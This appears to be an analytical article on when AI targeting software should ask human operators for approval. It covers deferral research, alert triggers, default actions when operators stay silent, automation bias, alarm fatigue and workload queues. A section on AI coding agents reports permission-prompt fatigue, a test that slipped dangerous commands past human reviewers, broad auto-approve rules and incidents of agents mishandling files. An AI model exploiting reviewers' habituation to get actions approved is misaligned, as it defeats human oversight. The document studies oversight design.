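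Chow's rule is the ping rule with r and H both set to 1. It assumes that handing over a case carries the same penalty every time, whoever receives it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) showed in *Predict Responsibly* how this assumption can lead to bad decisions. In their example, a program that detects skin cancer is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under a reject option, it would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty. It should also pass on more of the cases that the doctor knows well, even when it is fairly confident. They called this approach learning to defer, because the software learns from data on the person's decisions as well as its own.

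Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that when all errors are equally serious and consulting the expert has no downside, the software should defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right. A simpler method is to train the software first and compare its chance of being right with the expert's afterwards, but they found that software with limited capacity may then spread that capacity over every kind of case and do badly on all of them. If the software is instead trained with a record of the expert's decisions, it can concentrate on the cases that the expert gets wrong.

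Their result exposes an omission in the ping rule, which counts the errors that a person corrects but ignores the correct outcomes that a person spoils. Let w be the chance that a pinged operator changes a correct outcome into a wrong one, and suppose for simplicity that both kinds of error cost H. The rule becomes

p × r × H − (1 − p) × w × H > c

With p at 5 per cent and r at 0.5, the person corrects 2.5 per cent of the cases. If w is 2 per cent, the person also turns 1.9 per cent of the cases from right to wrong. The net gain of 0.6 per cent is worth 1.2 units when H = 200, barely enough to justify asking. If w is 3 per cent, the alerts do more harm than good even before counting the burden of interrupting the person. In targeting, the two kinds of error are rarely equally serious. Wrongly approving a strike can kill civilians, while wrongly refusing one may only lose an opportunity, or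 may leave friendly troops under fire.

This research is hard to apply to the military because deferral software needs many examples of what people decided and whether they were right. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data because real decisions were difficult to obtain and evaluate. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on everyday images, offensive language and chest X-rays, in several cases with simulated experts. A unit at war has fewer verified outcomes than a hospital, and its operators rotate.

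Several papers from 2026 drop the assumption that the expert is always the same and always available. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) treats a person's accuracy as changing with the workload so far, and sets upper and lower limits on how much work the person gets. If so, r varies, and the fortieth ping of a shift may be worth less than the fourth. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) considers experts who change over time. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most deferral systems learn their rule in advance from stored data, and proposes learning each agent's abilities during operation while respecting limits on their time. The method of Saketos and colleagues also learns during operation, but it assumes that the expert is always right, which is implausible for an operator under time pressure.

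### What should trigger a ping?

The system cannot observe p, so it has to rely on signs that an item may need judgment. Each sign detects some mistakes and misses others.

| Trigger | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Borderline cases, such as a vehicle scored 0.51 lorry and 0.49 launcher | Mistakes that the software makes confidently |
| High stakes | Any mistake, confident or not, in an action that could do great harm | Harm that the data don't show, such as an unmapped clinic |
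| Unfamiliar input | Objects, terrain or weather unlike the training data | Mistakes about things that look familiar, including good decoys |
| Disagreement between sources | An image and a radio intercept that point to different objects | Mistakes that all the sources share |
| Old data | A target that may have moved, or a building whose use may have changed | Recent data that are wrong |
| Change since approval | Civilians arriving, or a formation breaking up | Mistakes already present at approval, and changes that no sensor sees |

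Low confidence is the easiest trigger to build, because most classifiers already produce a confidence score. But the score can be high even when none of the labels fits. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for handing over a case: ambiguity, when either of two labels is plausible, and novelty, when the case is unlike anything in the training data. A typical classifier trained only on "launcher" and "lorry" has to divide 100 per cent between them. If it is shown a mobile crane for the first time, it may return "launcher, 0.97", because the score reflects only which label fits better and the crane looks much less like a lorry.

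Suppose a system makes 1,000 identifications, 900 of them with confidence scores above 0.95, and alerts the operator to the other 100. If 2 per cent of the high-scoring identifications and 30 per cent of the rest are wrong, the alerts cover 30 errors and miss 18. If the unit then moves to terrain where 10 per cent of the high-scoring identifications are wrong, the alerts miss 90 errors, and the operator may receive no more alerts than before.

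The system may also be unable to detect this because, as Saketos and colleagues explain, nobody checks the answers that software accepts on its own. If the software overestimates its reliability, it stops referring cases to experts and so loses the reviews that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm counters this by assuming the worst plausible accuracy until enough expert reviews have come in. People can also check a random sample of the confident cases, as they can with discarded images. Checking 2 per cent of the 900 would take 18 pings and, on the new terrain, would turn up about two errors. That is too few to protect individual targets, but over several days the checks would show that something had changed.

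A stakes trigger doesn't depend on the software's confidence, so it can catch these errors. It works better on proposed actions than on tracks. If H were 2,000, the threshold would fall to 0.1 per cent, which is the base rate in the earlier example, so the system would have to alert the operator about a typical track even without any sign of trouble. The same threshold would produce a manageable number of alerts if it were applied only to a few dozen proposed strikes.

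Sources can either confirm an alert or trigger one. Suppose the system alerts the operator only when two detectors agree. Each has 90 per cent detection and 2 per cent false alarms, and their errors are independent. The 10,000 tracks would then produce about eight true alerts and four false alarms a day, with about two misses, so two-thirds of the alerts would be real. If the same decoy can fool both detectors, much of this gain disappears. *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* tests this kind of cross-checking in intensive care, where it reports that 80 to 99 per cent of alarms are false.

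A system can also wait for the same sensor to repeat its warning before alerting the operator. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* reports that requiring several warnings within a set period cut the false-alarm ratio from about 21 to 3 per cent, while the share of sepsis patients detected fell from 93 to 88 per cent. Waiting also delays the alert, and a unit tracking a launcher may have less time to spare than a hospital.

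Alerting the operator whenever sources disagree has the opposite effect on the number of alerts. The same two detectors would disagree on about 390 ordinary tracks a day and only about two that need judgment, so roughly 0.5 per cent of alerts would need judgment, below the 1 per cent threshold. Disagreement is a better trigger later, when staff have nominated a few dozen targets and an alert about a mismatch over one target's identity could stop a strike on the wrong vehicle.

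The last two triggers concern time. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so by then it could be anywhere in an area of about 314 square kilometres. A sensible age limit for target information therefore depends on the target. A warehouse will stay where it is, but the people inside may change within minutes.

Checking for changes since approval is more precise but needs more information. To detect that the tanks in Just Security's example had scattered, the system would need a record of the facts on which the approval rested, such as the number of vehicles, their position and the absence of civilians, and a sensor still observing the tanks. If the sensor leaves, the lack of an alert may mean only that the system can no longer detect changes, so it should go back to the age limit.

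Combining triggers covers more kinds of error, but their false alarms add up. Six triggers that each fired on 1 per cent of ordinary tracks could produce nearly 600 false alarms a day.

### When the approval request is required anyway

Everything so far concerns optional pings. Where law or policy requires a human decision, the system must send an approval request even if p × r × H is far below c.

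American policy requires an operator to select the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon. Suppose a designer calculated that asking the operator wasn't worthwhile when the error risk was below 1 per cent, and removed that step for those targets. The software would then be selecting them, and the weapon would count as autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, which normally requires senior reviews for such weapons. A Pentagon official quoted by NDTV said that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". To keep that assurance, the department needs its software to ask a person about each selection, including the easy ones.

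Similar requirements exist outside targeting. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports on an instruction that took effect in September 2026. The instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires human review and approval of any AI-generated change to security-critical or safety-critical functions, with no exception for changes the software rates as safe.

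There are good reasons not to let the calculation decide whether to interrupt the operator. The estimate of p usually comes from the same system whose mistakes the operator is meant to catch, and it is least reliable when that system is confident but wrong. The rule also treats the operator only as a way to correct mistakes. The law assigns proportionality judgments to people, and a low score for "needs judgment" is not a substitute for that judgment. Fixed approval requirements can waste attention on routine requests while a more doubtful item waits. This is a strong argument for keeping the list of required approvals short, but a weaker one for letting the software decide which of them to skip.

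The list of required approvals is not settled. According to Just Security, the United States in 2016 described its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" as deliberately vague, because the right level varies with the operating environment. NDTV reports that the targeting doctrine of April 2026 suggests the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update of the Pentagon's directive, also calls for annual reviews of it. Designers would therefore do well to store the required approvals separately from the adjustable thresholds, so that the list can be updated when policy changes but operators cannot alter it to reduce alerts during busy periods.

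Required requests still use up attention, so they raise the threshold for optional alerts. An operator who must decide on 40 proposed strikes in an eight-hour shift, at five minutes each, has 280 minutes left, enough for 140 alerts at two minutes each. In the 10,000-track example, the lenient setting produces about 209 alerts and the strict one about 57. This operator would therefore need the strict setting or one between the two, and would miss up to two more of the ten tracks that matter than with the lenient setting.

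## Should the system wait for approval or act unless stopped, and what should it show?

Every approval request needs a rule for what the system does if nobody answers. Operators may be busy, lose their radio link or be unable to decide. The rule designers choose determines which mistake an unanswered request will produce.

### Four arrangements

Under approval by consent, the system waits for someone to approve an action before starting it. Under approval by exception, it starts as soon as it is ready and continues unless someone stops it. A timed veto is a form of approval by exception in which the system announces the action and waits a fixed period, such as 30 seconds, before starting. Under advance approval, a commander authorises a class of actions beforehand, with limits on target type, area, time and weapon, and the system sends no approval requests for individual cases within those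 limits.

| Arrangement | Operator busy | Operator out of contact | Operator unsure | Error that silence produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The request waits, and the target may leave | Nothing happens | Nothing happens until the operator decides | A lost opportunity, or a defence that comes too late |
| Exception | The action goes ahead unchecked | The action goes ahead and nobody can stop it | The action goes ahead while the operator thinks | A wrongful strike |
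| Timed veto | The action goes ahead when time runs out | The same, unless the system checks the link | The operator must refuse before the deadline or let the action go ahead | A wrongful strike that more time might have prevented |
| Advance approval | No effect, since there is no request | The action goes ahead if it appears to fall within the limits | The operator may not know that a doubtful case has come up | Repeated wrongful strikes, if the limits are wrong or the facts have changed |

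Which default does less harm depends on the stakes. Let q be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, H the harm done by acting on a wrong one, and L the loss from failing to act on a right one. If nobody answers, acting costs q × H on average and waiting costs (1 − q) × L. Acting is the better default only when

q < L / (L + H)

If H is 200 and L is 10, acting unless stopped is the better default only if q is below about 5 per cent. For a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow, L might be 1, and q would have to be below 0.5 per cent. For a missile heading towards a crowded ship, L might be 2,000, and acting would be the better default unless the software were more than 91 per cent likely to be wrong. This is why a force might accept a timed veto for missile defence but insist on consent for a planned strike. As with the ping rule, the weakness is that q usually comes from the software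 that the operator is supposed to check.

If an enemy jams the link, a system that waits for approval won't attack, while one that acts unless stopped will continue its attack and the operator can't veto it. A timed veto would be safer if the countdown started only after the operator's screen confirmed that it was displaying the request, and if the system went back to waiting for approval when the link dropped.

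American policy also narrows the choice, because an operator who stays silent has hardly selected a target. If software chose the target and fired unless someone objected, the weapon would look much more like an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If the operator had already selected the target and the veto applied only to the moment of firing, the weapon would fit more easily into the semi-autonomous category.

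Advance approval lets the system act when communications fail completely, as approval by exception does, but a commander has at least authorised that class of action and set its limits beforehand. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, describes a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. Scherrenburg writes in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence* that a missile defence system can respond by itself within set parameters once every subsystem shows a green signal, but he warns that events may fall outside what those signals were designed to cover.

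A mistake in an advance approval can also affect every strike it covers. If an approval covers 20 strikes and the software misidentifies 5 per cent of targets, one wrongful strike is expected, and no operator will have reviewed it beforehand. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an opinion essay published by the US National Defense University, proposes mandatory human checkpoints when a situation crosses defined escalation thresholds, with auditable decision logs. Under a standing approval to attack rocket launchers, a checkpoint might apply when a launcher stops near houses, or after the third strike in an hour.

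### How well people use the chance to say no

Requiring approval is a safeguard only if people understand what they are approving. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In each scenario, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the proposed action. They did particularly badly at catching the automation's faults, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

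Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the system and to the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. The task was civilian, but a targeting request could easily have the same flaw. An operator might approve a strike on the launcher without realising that the approval also covered a second strike if the first missed.

People who supervise by exception also have to judge when to step in. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers, using the rules of a proposed system in which controllers would manage only exceptions. Early on, a controller has little evidence to justify stepping in, but waiting for clear evidence may leave too little time to solve the problem.

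Experiments with simulated military aircraft have not settled whether a system should wait for approval (consent) or act unless stopped (exception). Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared both with manual control for one person supervising up to four aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that consent produced the best performance and situation awareness, but that a follow-up study in 2004 found no difference.

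Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment with 12 people, including students, officer cadets and serving military personnel. Each supervised four simulated armed aircraft in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. Three people used each of four versions of the software. One showed the schedule as a table of text, and another as a timeline. The third also highlighted periods when the operator was likely to be overloaded, and suggested changes. The fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically, after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to veto each action.

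Participants occasionally received a chat message that a target was no longer on the list. They still destroyed seven such targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet sessions. The error rates were roughly 19 and 4 per cent, since each person had about three chances to make this error in a busy session and two in a quiet one. People with the timed veto made more of these errors than those with the timeline or the suggestions, which Cummings and Mitchell took as a sign of automation bias. But the differences between versions were not statistically significant, and with three people per version they could easily be due to chance. The group with the text table also made more errors, even though its members had to fire every weapon themselves, so requiring a deliberate act evidently did not guarantee that people would check the target first.

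*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), the full report on the experiment, found that the timed veto performed best on several measures, even though aircraft destroyed friendly targets more often under it. A force that judged the system by its overall score might therefore choose the arrangement that produced more of the worst kind of error.

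Using both arrangements in one system could lead operators to misjudge what it will do. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises US Air Force experiments in which participants assigned tasks to aircraft and then planned new routes for them. Participants performed better when both steps had a similar level of automation. When the levels differed, they sometimes acted on a mistaken belief about how the software was set. Operators could make the same mistake if some requests wait for approval and others go ahead without it, so every request should show what will happen if nobody answers.

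### One person, many machines

Approval by exception and advance approval appeal to armed forces partly because they let one person supervise more machines. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied commanders who each supervised a mixed swarm of ground and air robots during field exercises for a DARPA programme at US Army urban training sites. The commanders rated their workload every ten minutes. In the final exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, they also wore sensors, and an algorithm used the readings to estimate their workload. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reports that commanders were overloaded only 3 per cent of the time in one particularly demanding exercise. Oregon State University, where Adams works, reports that the estimates crossed the overload threshold frequently but for only a few minutes at a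 time.

Those few minutes of overload matter for a timed veto because a 30-second veto period could begin and end well within one overload. If requests arrived evenly, 3 in 100 would reach an overloaded commander, but the real share would probably be higher because requests and other work tend to peak together. Completing a mission with 100 robots is also a different task from judging 100 proposed attacks.

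A change in the number of machines can itself add to an operator's workload. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 online participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload. They tended to report more effort after a small drop in the number of drones than when the number had stayed the same throughout. This effect mostly disappeared when the number changed by eight or more, but accuracy fell when it rose by that much. The task involved no decisions, and according to the paper, software could do most such monitoring. Still, an operator who has just handed over half a swarm may not be ready for a difficult request straight away.

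### What a request should contain

An operator needs enough information to disagree with the recommendation: the evidence and its age, the uncertainty, the strongest sign that the recommendation is wrong, the alternatives and the time left. Olson and Sarter's results suggest also showing a full list of what the system will do if the operator approves.

The age of evidence should be counted from when a person or sensor last observed the target, because a file updated yesterday may rely on an observation from nine years ago. The request should also separate what a sensor recorded, such as "a long vehicle under netting", from what the software inferred, such as "launcher".

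Operators also need to see how uncertain each item is. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the third version of the software shaded future periods of heavy workload. Predictions for the next five minutes were very likely to come true and those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead were much less likely to, but the shading did not show the difference. In the busy sessions, participants using this version treated all the predictions as equally likely and performed worst. The display also has to state what a score measures. A score of 94 per cent might be the chance that the object is a launcher, or only the chance that two images show the same object.

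The system should show the strongest evidence against an action next to the approval button. In the same experiment, the message that should have stopped a shot appeared in a chat window, while the veto box showed only whether the aircraft was about to arm or fire. Participants had to connect the two themselves. A better veto box would have shown that the target was no longer on the list. If the software has not searched for contrary evidence, the approval request should state this, because operators may otherwise be reassured by an empty field.

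The alternatives should include waiting and looking again, as well as other weapons. Showing the surroundings can also help. Ruff and Calhoun describe an aid for operators who switch between the cameras of two drones. The display rose to a wide view and then descended to the second camera's scene, instead of cutting straight to it. This delayed the new picture by several seconds but improved decisions about where to point the camera. The results also supported letting operators control the wide view.

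The system should show the reason for a time limit. An operator who reads "The launcher will probably leave in six minutes" learns how long the target is likely to stay, while a bare 30-second countdown may reflect only a software setting.

All this information takes time to read. In one of the Air Force experiments, people took longer to plan routes with a highly automated aid because they checked its imperfect answers. Checking is worthwhile if the aid is often wrong, but it reduces the time automation saves. A sensible compromise is to show one line per item and let the operator open its source.

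### Judging first, explanations and pauses

Another way to counter automation bias is to use forcing functions, which make people think before they see or accept the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. One asked for the person's own decision before showing the AI's recommendation, another made the person wait for the recommendation, and a third showed it only on request. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, though they still followed some. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced this overreliance, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more.

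Asking for a judgment first can also make people too slow to change their minds. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. In the ping rule, this method may raise both r, the chance that the person corrects an error, and w, the chance that the person spoils a correct outcome. Whether it helps depends on how often the software is wrong.

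Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found that, across maze-solving tasks with a total of 731 people, participants relied less on wrong answers when an explanation made checking much easier than solving the problem themselves. A sentence such as "the shape and heat signature match a launcher" gives an operator little to check. If the system instead marks the supposed launch tube on the image, the operator can see that it is a drainpipe.

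All three studies used civilian tasks in which a delay could not get anyone killed. A forced pause is far better suited to a planned strike on a building than to defense against an incoming missile. Even for planned strikes, a pause that gives operators no new information or question may only teach them to wait until the button becomes active.

### When to deliver it

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a person who steers an uncrewed aircraft while eight software agents search for information that might affect its mission. With immediate interruption, an agent that finds something stops the person's work at once. With negotiated interruption, the agent signals that it has found something, and the person decides when or whether to look. With mediated interruption, another program chooses when to interrupt. With scheduled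 interruption, messages arrive at fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

A civilian laboratory experiment compared ways of interrupting people, including immediate, negotiated and scheduled interruption. Its 36 participants played a game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch falling characters, while 80 matching questions interrupted them in each trial of four and a half minutes. They played best when they could negotiate the timing of interruptions, and worst when interruptions came on a schedule. When interrupted immediately, they answered the questions fastest but made the most mistakes. They left more questions unanswered with negotiated and scheduled interruption.

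McFarlane recommends negotiation unless small differences in timing are critical, when immediate interruption is better. An interruption every 3.4 seconds is far more frequent than most headquarters would produce, so the effects may differ in size there. The trade-off between speed and accuracy probably still applies, and it matters for approval requests because a quick approval may be a mistake.

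Negotiation suits approval by consent, since a postponed request just waits. It does not work with a timed veto, because postponing the request has the same effect as approving it. A request to veto a weapon already in flight therefore has to interrupt the operator at once. Mediation could hold a less urgent request until the operator has finished tracking a vehicle, but someone then has to check that the mediating program isn't delaying something important. A fixed schedule suits routine work, such as the random checks on confident identifications described in the previous section.

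After an alert, the screen should also return the operator to the unfinished step of the interrupted task. McFarlane describes a Northwest Airlines crew that air traffic control interrupted during a preflight checklist. The crew never went back to the list, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

### A request rewritten

Suppose a database lists a building as an army store. Soldiers moved out years ago, and a clinic has since moved in. An operator receives this request:

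> Target 114: MILITARY STORAGE. Confidence 94%. Strike recommended.
> Proceeding in 30 seconds. APPROVE / CANCEL

The label comes from the old database entry, and the 94 per cent is only the chance that the building in the image is the one in the database. An operator who is busy or trusts the figure will let the strike go ahead.

A better version begins with a recent image of the building and its surroundings, without a label or a recommendation, and asks what the building is used for now: military, civilian or cannot tell. After the operator answers, the screen shows the request:

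Suppose that at 14:30 the system proposes a strike on building 114, and the operator must judge whether it is still a military store. The alert should show the evidence for and against. The database lists an army store, which a person last confirmed in March 2017. However, a public map has listed a clinic there since 2024, and a drone image from the previous day shows people queuing at the door and no military vehicles. The alert should also say that it is not known who is inside now, because no sensor has observed the building since 16:10 the previous day, and that the 94% score means only that the image and the database entry show the same building. It should list the operator's options, which are to send a drone (18 minutes), ask intelligence staff to recheck, refuse, or approve. If the operator approves, one aircraft drops one bomb, and any further strike needs a new request. The aircraft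 is available until 18:00, and nothing suggests that the building's use is about to change. If nobody answers, there is no strike, and the request goes to the duty officer at 15:00.

The new version waits for the operator's approval instead of acting unless stopped within a set time, because little is lost by waiting when the target is a building. It also shows the operator which fact is in doubt, the building's present use, and a way to check it. Reading it might take two minutes instead of ten seconds, but a planned strike can usually wait that long.

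The request still depends on the filters described earlier. If nobody had connected the public map to the target file and no drone had flown over, the line for contrary evidence could show only that the system had not checked any other source. The only warning on the screen would be the date of March 2017.

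## What happens when operators are alerted too often or too rarely?

The ping rule treats r, the chance that an alerted operator corrects a mistake, as a fixed number. In practice, r depends on how many alerts the operator has already had and how many of them were real. In the 10,000-track example, the strict setting became the better choice once r fell from 0.5 to below about 0.47, and too many alerts could plausibly cause a much bigger drop. Too few alerts can leave operators without the knowledge they need to step in.

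### Crying wolf

People who have had many false alarms respond to later alarms slowly or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, after a 1984 book by Shlomo Breznitz. It also occurs outside the laboratory, where public hazard warnings with a high false-alarm ratio become less effective over time at getting people to act, according to the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023).

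Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four laboratory experiments with 256 people, who used an alarm system for one task while doing others. Depending on the group, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the alarms were real. When participants had no way to check an alarm and no more than half were real, most left a significant number unanswered.

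Some people in such experiments match probabilities, answering about 80 per cent of alarms if about 80 per cent are real. Under the lenient setting, where about 4 per cent of alerts are real, an operator who did this would answer about 9 of the 209 alerts a day. If the operator had no other information for telling real alerts from false ones, those nine would include, on average, only 0.4 of the day's nine real alerts.

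The effect was much smaller when participants could check alarms against other data, even if checking took more effort. But the benefit depended on how much other work they had. Alerts, like approval requests, should therefore come with the evidence behind them.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alert system. Compliance means acting when the system sends an alert. Reliance means taking no action and continuing other work while it sends none. If the two are independent, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

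Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this prediction with 32 students in an experiment funded by the US Army. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials. One group worked unaided. The other three each heard a different spoken alert, which was always right, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both imperfect alerts were right in 60 per cent of trials. One gave 32 false alarms, and the other missed 32 of the 40 times the gauge left its safe range.

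| Aid | Response time, all failures | Response time after a correct alert | Sensitivity in detecting failures (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 s | no alerts | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.42 s | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.91 s | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 0.88 s | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

False alarms damaged both compliance and reliance, while misses damaged only reliance. Students who had heard many false alarms took about four times as long to answer a correct alert, probably because they checked the gauge first. When no alert had sounded, they also tracked the target worse than students with the perfect aid, which suggests they were watching the gauge when they could have ignored it. Students with the miss-prone aid also tracked worse, but they answered its alerts as fast as students with the perfect aid.

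One explanation from Dixon and colleagues is that false alarms could make people doubt the whole system because they are obvious at once, while a miss may go unnoticed. The groups were small, with seven or eight people in each analysis. Failures were also far more common than most military emergencies. Even in the group with false alarms, 56 per cent of alerts were real.

Experiments with simulated drones have had similar results. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people as they flew a drone, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems. Frequent false alarms drew their attention towards the system gauges and away from their other tasks.

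The wider evidence on independence is mixed. Manzey and colleagues list experiments that support it and others that challenge it, including a later one by Meyer himself and two colleagues. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined data from earlier experiments and found that people more often acted on alerts without checking when more of the alerts were real, and trusted silence more when it was more often correct. In his own experiments, participants adjusted the two behaviours separately. If false alarms do make operators trust silence less, a lower alert threshold will also lead them to spend time checking things the system has correctly left alone, which the ping rule does not account for.

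Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated how unreliable an aid can be before people do better without it. They fitted a line relating reliability to benefit across 35 comparisons from 20 studies. The benefit disappeared at a reliability of about 70 per cent. People evidently kept depending on poor aids that they would have done better to ignore.

The 70 per cent figure is a poor guide to buying a military system, because it combines false alarms and misses into one number. Both imperfect aids in the students' experiment were 60 per cent reliable, but only the one with false alarms was clearly worse for detecting failures than no aid. Overall reliability is also misleading when events are rare. A system that never sent an alert would be useless, yet it would be right about 99.9 per cent of the 10,000 tracks.

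### Too few alerts

An operator who receives few alerts may spend hours watching for something that almost never happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators had to watch for faint and infrequent signals. He asked people to watch a moving clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. People missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

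Operators also have a good reason to stop checking tracks themselves. Under the lenient setting, only one of about 9,790 tracks without an alert needs a person's judgment, so random checks would almost never find it. But not checking becomes dangerous when a sensor fails or the software is used in conditions it was not built for, because the operator then has to take over without having followed events.

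Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied such a takeover by having people do a navigation task with an expert system, an early kind of decision support software. When the system failed, people with lower situation awareness, a poorer grasp of what was going on, took longer to make decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the change from active work to passive monitoring was the most likely cause of the lower awareness. The size of the loss depended heavily on how much control people had kept.

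Sending more alerts would not solve this, since frequent false alarms also distract operators from the overall picture. It would be better to leave them some of the work, such as identifying a few tracks themselves each hour or choosing between three options instead of accepting one. They would also keep practising skills they might need after a failure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI agents, warns that reviewers can lose those skills over time, and that review may stop working long before any serious error gets through.

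### People who approve AI requests all day

Some of the best recent evidence on repeated approval comes from software developers who use AI coding agents, programs that write and run code and often ask permission before they execute a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. A high approval rate alone is only weak evidence that users approve without checking, because most of the commands are harmless.

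To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) caught it. The catch rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. In the ping rule, with H = 200 and c = 1, this drop in the catch rate, r, would raise the threshold from about 3 per cent to 10 per cent. The system should therefore ask about fewer items as the session goes on, or give the reviewer a break.

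Anthropic's classifier, a program that approves or blocks commands, stopped 937 of the same 1,053. Human review would have stopped only six more. But Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify replacing most of the requests. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, whereas an officer approving a strike has far more reason to read carefully. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. The decline over a session is probably more relevant to the military than the 13.6 per cent average, though nobody knows how steep it would be for strikes.

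Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents as part of their real work. They studied 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4 per cent in the latest tenth, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

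Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. That evidence is weaker than it seems, since reviewers also have little to comment on when they find nothing wrong. The agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved. The median time from submission to review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may reflect a growing backlog.

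Too many requests can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reported that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that approved some commands automatically, and that most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had approved actions automatically. A tired commander might similarly widen an advance approval to stop the requests. The commander would appear to have decided to trust the system, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving.

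### Hours and queues

The lenient setting's 209 alerts a day would take one person about seven hours at two minutes each, not counting the time needed to return to the interrupted task. Even very short interruptions can make people lose their place. In a laboratory study by Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), people worked through a fixed series of steps, and interruptions of about 4.4 seconds tripled the rate of errors in the order of the steps.

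If getting back to work takes one more minute, each alert takes three minutes in all, and the day's alerts take about 10.5 hours:

209 × 3 = 627 minutes

One person cannot do that in an eight-hour shift, even with no other duties. The operator from the earlier example, who spends 200 minutes of a shift on 40 proposed strikes, would have time for 93 alerts instead of 140. Reviewers can also catch up by spending less time on each item. A later section covers reports that officers in Gaza spent only seconds on each target.

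Three operators working successive shifts could handle 209 alerts if they arrived evenly over 24 hours, since each would be busy only 44 per cent of the time. But alerts come in bunches. Suppose they arrive at random, one operator handles them in order, and each takes exactly three minutes. If ρ is the share of time the operator is busy, the average wait in minutes before the operator starts on an alert is

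3ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ))

| Alerts per hour | Operator busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7 | 44% | about 1 minute |
| 16 | 80% | 6 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 13.5 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 28.5 minutes |

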